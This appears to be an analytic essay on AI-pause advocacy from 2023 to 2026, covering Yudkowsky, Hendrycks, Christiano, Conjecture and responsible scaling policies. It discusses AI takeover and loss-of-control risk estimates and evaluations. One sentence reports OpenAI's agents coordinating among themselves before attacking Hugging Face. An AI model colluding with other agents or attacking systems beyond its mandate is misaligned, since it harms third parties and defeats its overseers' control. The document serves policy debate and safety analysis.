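The proposed airstrikes caused the most alarm. In a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, posted there as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader objected that he wanted governments to commit to pre-emptive attacks, even on nuclear powers. Yudkowsky replied in notes to the TIME essay that all law ultimately rests on force and that he preferred to be open about the consequences. He said he had not suggested using nuclear weapons first, but that allied countries should be willing to bomb a dangerous data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. They should announce this well in advance,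 he wrote, so that nobody misjudged them. He cited Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

These replies clear up a misreading, but Yudkowsky still accepts some risk of nuclear war. Whether that is reasonable depends mostly on how likely the data centre is to cause human extinction. Someone who thinks this nearly certain will accept a great deal of risk to stop it, but for someone who puts the chance at a few percent and doubts that this particular data centre would produce a superintelligence at all, the strike could easily be the greater danger. Bourgon's statement to the Senate doesn't mention airstrikes and relies on export controls to restrain countries that don't join.

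A halt would also deprive the world of benefits that more advanced AI could bring, in medicine for example. MIRI accepts this loss and tries to limit it. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current, safe applications, and Yudkowsky considered an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology, although he would have dropped it at once if it complicated the ban. MIRI doesn't want the halt to be permanent, and has said that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. But people who are ill now could miss treatments that faster development might have found in time. For them, the case for a halt depends on MIRI's claim that faster development would kill them too.

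## A warning without a demand: Hendrycks and Christiano

FLI and MIRI both publicly called for AI development to stop, but disagreed about how long. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, published a warning without a specific demand. Paul Christiano, who ran ARC, signed the warning and then promoted a stop that a lab would make only if its own tests showed it was necessary.

### Why one sentence

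Hendrycks had defended the pause letter to Reuters, saying it was sensible to think about unlikely events with devastating consequences. His own statement, two months later, was much shorter and made no demand. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Hendrycks thought a longer statement could lose its core message and that "people might object to small details". Both had just happened to FLI's letter, as people who agreed that AI was dangerous argued for weeks about the six months, the comparison with GPT-4 and the mention of lost jobs.

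The extinction statement is 22 words long and makes no proposals, so it left much less to argue about. Hendrycks hoped it would lead people to think more about policies that could reduce the risk.

He also wanted to create common knowledge. Many researchers were worried in private, but someone who thinks she is the only worried person in her department may keep quiet. If her colleagues do the same, they never find out that they agree. An anonymous survey would help a little, but a public list of names is better because everyone on it can see who else signed and knows that the others can see it too. Hendrycks told The New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only privately.

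CAIS could have done this better. One supporter complained that it had stopped publishing new names shortly before the release. An academic looking for worried colleagues needed to know who had signed at her own university, and Geoffrey Hinton's name did little to help her find them.

But the statement's brevity did bring in the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sam Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer pointed out that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced, but it didn't call for a pause. The Center for AI Safety also listed professors from Chinese universities, experts on pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia among the signatories. After that, it was difficult to dismiss the fear of extinction as one held only by a few eccentrics or the labs' critics.

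### The charge that it served the labs

Meyer thought the statement attracted the lab heads in large part because it lacked detail. He thought it made their technology sound powerful and left them free to do as they liked. He was clearly right on the second point, since the statement contained no demands.

The suggestion that the statement was good publicity is harder to assess. Hinton had just left Google, and many other signatories were academics with no model to sell, so advertising can't explain their signatures. But even if others signed for good reasons, a company can still benefit from the statement, since it may look candid and responsible for signing or gain influence over the rules that follow.

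Critics also complained about present harms, as they had with the pause letter. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about what corporations were already doing in the name of AI, and not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the Terminator films. Hendrycks replied on Twitter that societies can manage several risks at once, and that ignoring either present or future harms would be reckless. In the CAIS press release, he named malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks.

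His reply is reasonable but incomplete. A government can try to prevent extinction and also act against biased software, but legislators have limited time, and Hendrycks did not show that they would divide it well. Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner who signed, had more reason than most to fear competition for attention. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

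Several governments responded in public. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said his government was looking very carefully at the risk. When reporters asked the White House press secretary about the statement, she said the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence out in her annual address to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate change. These leaders were plainly reacting to the statement, so its influence is easier to trace than most. But it is not clear that it led any of them to adopt a policy they would not have adopted anyway. Sunak, for example, had met the heads of the same three labs the week before.

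### CAIS after the statement

CAIS soon began to support specific laws. Its political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm.

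OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic wrote, after lawmakers had amended it, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The chief executives of both companies had signed the extinction statement, so their signatures were a poor guide to which legal duties their companies would accept. OpenAI's opposition doesn't prove that Altman signed insincerely, since a person can fear extinction and still think a particular bill is bad.

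Hendrycks had a possible conflict of interest of his own, because he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools that critics said stood to gain from SB 1047. He gave up his stake. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

In March 2025 Hendrycks turned to relations between states in "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper he wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety presented it in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. The three rejected a moratorium as unrealistic because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking. Without reliable verification, each country would also suspect the others of working in secret and would continue its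 own work.

They proposed deterrence instead. A state that saw a rival trying to gain sole control of superintelligence could sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in an extreme case, by bombing data centres. If every state expected sabotage, none would try. Yudkowsky had also been willing to see data centres bombed, but to enforce an international ban, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted the threat to work without one.

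Their objection to a moratorium also applies, to some extent, to their own plan. Deterrence requires each state to know roughly what its rivals are building, and a state that knows this could also check whether they were obeying a moratorium. One advantage of sabotage is that it needs no agreement beforehand, but it could lead to war, especially if a government misjudges a rival's progress.

CAIS's relations with the labs had become much worse by 2026. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described how OpenAI's agents had communicated and worked together before attacking the AI company Hugging Face, and reported that members of Congress were demanding action. In November, CAIS joined the public condemnation of Anthropic, although the signature of Anthropic's chief executive had added weight to the 2023 statement.

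### Christiano's conditional stop

Christiano's main proposal came from ARC's evaluations team, which later became a separate organisation, METR. In September 2023 the team published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which set out the kind of conditional promise that Conjecture would soon attack.

Suppose a lab's newest model can't yet help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under the pause letter, the lab would immediately stop training anything stronger. Under a responsible scaling policy, it could continue but would have to keep testing. If a later model gave real help with weapons, the lab would have to stop until it had the protections it had promised, such as security good enough to keep criminals from stealing the model. If those protections were ready in time, it would never have to stop. A conditional stop therefore disrupts development less when the danger is far away, but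 it depends on the tests detecting the danger early and on the lab keeping its word.

A month later, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that he thought the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause at once. If the world were united behind reducing catastrophic risk, he thought, a long, enforced global pause that also covered the production of some computer hardware would reduce that risk far more than good policies could. But the world was not united, the costs would be high, and he did not expect governments to agree without much clearer evidence of danger.

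He was less sure about a pause in the West alone, because chips would pile up and speed later progress, and some of the work might move to countries with laxer rules. This objection is more specific than the common complaint that China would win, because it also applies if nobody else takes the lead.

Neither Christiano nor ARC's evaluations team thought voluntary policies were enough. Christiano wanted regulation and eventually international coordination. He thought a competent state would already be requiring more protections before anyone trained larger models. Some of those protections would take a long time to build, so regulation would often cause temporary pauses in practice.

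Christiano guessed that very good policies could cut the risk to about a tenth of what it would otherwise be. One reader found this wild, arguing that a few years' delay would not be enough if making AI safe is extremely hard. The reader expected even a strong international treaty to lower the risk only from about 60 to 50 percent. Christiano answered that a good policy would then require a much longer stop, and that he was assuming international regulation as well. His tenfold figure therefore does not describe voluntary policies. He also conceded that private companies causing a 1 percent risk of extinction would not be "responsible", and that the name might give people a false sense of security.

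Anthropic had published the first such policy in September 2023. Christiano liked its concrete test thresholds and thought there was a well over 90 percent chance that they would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. One of his criticisms, which turned out to be important, was that Anthropic could change the policy by publishing the change and getting its own board's approval. He would have preferred independent oversight.

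### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

Connor Leahy of Conjecture thought people like Christiano were doing harm. In October 2023, Leahy and his colleague Gabriel Alfour published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly supported only what seemed feasible. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive.

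Leahy and Gabe called Christiano's the "loudest silence" and said others were using his policies to make continued scaling look safe. Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the extreme end of an already extreme position, and ARC had called its own version a "pragmatic middle ground". As a result, the people Leahy and Gabe lobbied kept telling them that most safety experts did not want a stop. They invited anyone who did to say so publicly.

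Christiano had in effect just done so. He replied with a link to his post on scaling policies, written a week earlier because several people had asked for his views. He said he had never hidden his opinion of the dangers, and often remarked that building AI later and more slowly would be safer. The accusation of silence looks wrong in his case, though Leahy and Gabe may not have seen the post when they wrote.

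Another reply in the same discussion questioned whether safety researchers held the belief that the essay attributed to them. The commenter gave some rough numbers for the chance of an AI catastrophe:

- 35 percent overall
- 25 percent if an American executive order paused scaling in 2024
- 5 percent if a good regulator made something like responsible scaling policies compulsory
- 3 percent if the whole world stopped all AI progress, including hardware, for at least ten years

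Someone with these numbers could favour regulation over a simple pause without hiding anything. The commenter admitted the numbers were not carefully considered, and the 5 percent depends heavily on a regulator that did not exist. But the numbers show that "stop" can mean very different things, and that a pause on training alone may be one of the weaker versions.

Participants also disagreed about whether people should have to state their ideal policy. One compared it to making climate scientists declare that ending capitalism would solve climate change, a claim that would damage their cause even if it were true. Another answered that an expert can say both what would work best and what is achievable. The second position seems stronger, since Christiano's own post did both in a few paragraphs.

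The criticism is stronger against ARC's evaluations team than against Christiano. The team called its proposal pragmatic without arguing that a pause was unworkable. A policymaker who read only that document could easily have missed that Christiano thought a global pause would be safer. Some objected that leaving something out is not lying, but Gabe called such replies disappointing in a follow-up, *On lies and liars*.

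### How the policies fared

The evaluations team separated from ARC and took the name METR in late 2023. METR's staff page *Paul Christiano* confirms that the group began as an ARC project and that Christiano, once its adviser and board member, is no longer affiliated with it.

The idea spread quickly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Christiano had predicted that voluntary policies would make regulation easier. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives this some support, reporting that the policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

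Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review.

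Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred that it drop them openly rather than break them silently. The episode supports Leahy and Gabe's suspicion that a conditional promise would not restrain a lab. It also supports Christiano's warning that voluntary commitments can't replace regulation, since Anthropic gave up the promise partly because of competition.

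### Christiano in government and at OpenAI

Christiano left ARC in 2024 to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job was to design and run tests of the most capable models for abilities that could threaten national security. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

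Christiano is now back at ARC, and lists himself as its executive director and as a technical adviser to the government centre. ARC is trying to explain mathematically why neural networks behave as they do, so that developers can predict when a model will misbehave. He estimates a chance of about 10 percent that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete.

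In September 2026, he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board. In his government role, he has to stay out of all model evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI.

Leahy and Gabe had criticised safety experts who keep quiet to preserve their influence with labs. Christiano (2026) did not keep quiet when he joined a lab's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and wanted developers to slow down as necessary.

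Two months later he went further, speaking as a private citizen to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. He gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and said the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He argued that the labs should pause progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China might steal a superintelligence while the labs were still building it, and it would then be too dangerous for the labs to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, noted that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same dangers ten years earlier.

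His call for a pause is consistent with what he wrote in 2023. He thought then that continuing was defensible because the immediate risk was low and a developer could plan to react as it rose. By November 2026 he believed the risk had risen and the labs' security was still too weak for them to slow down safely later.
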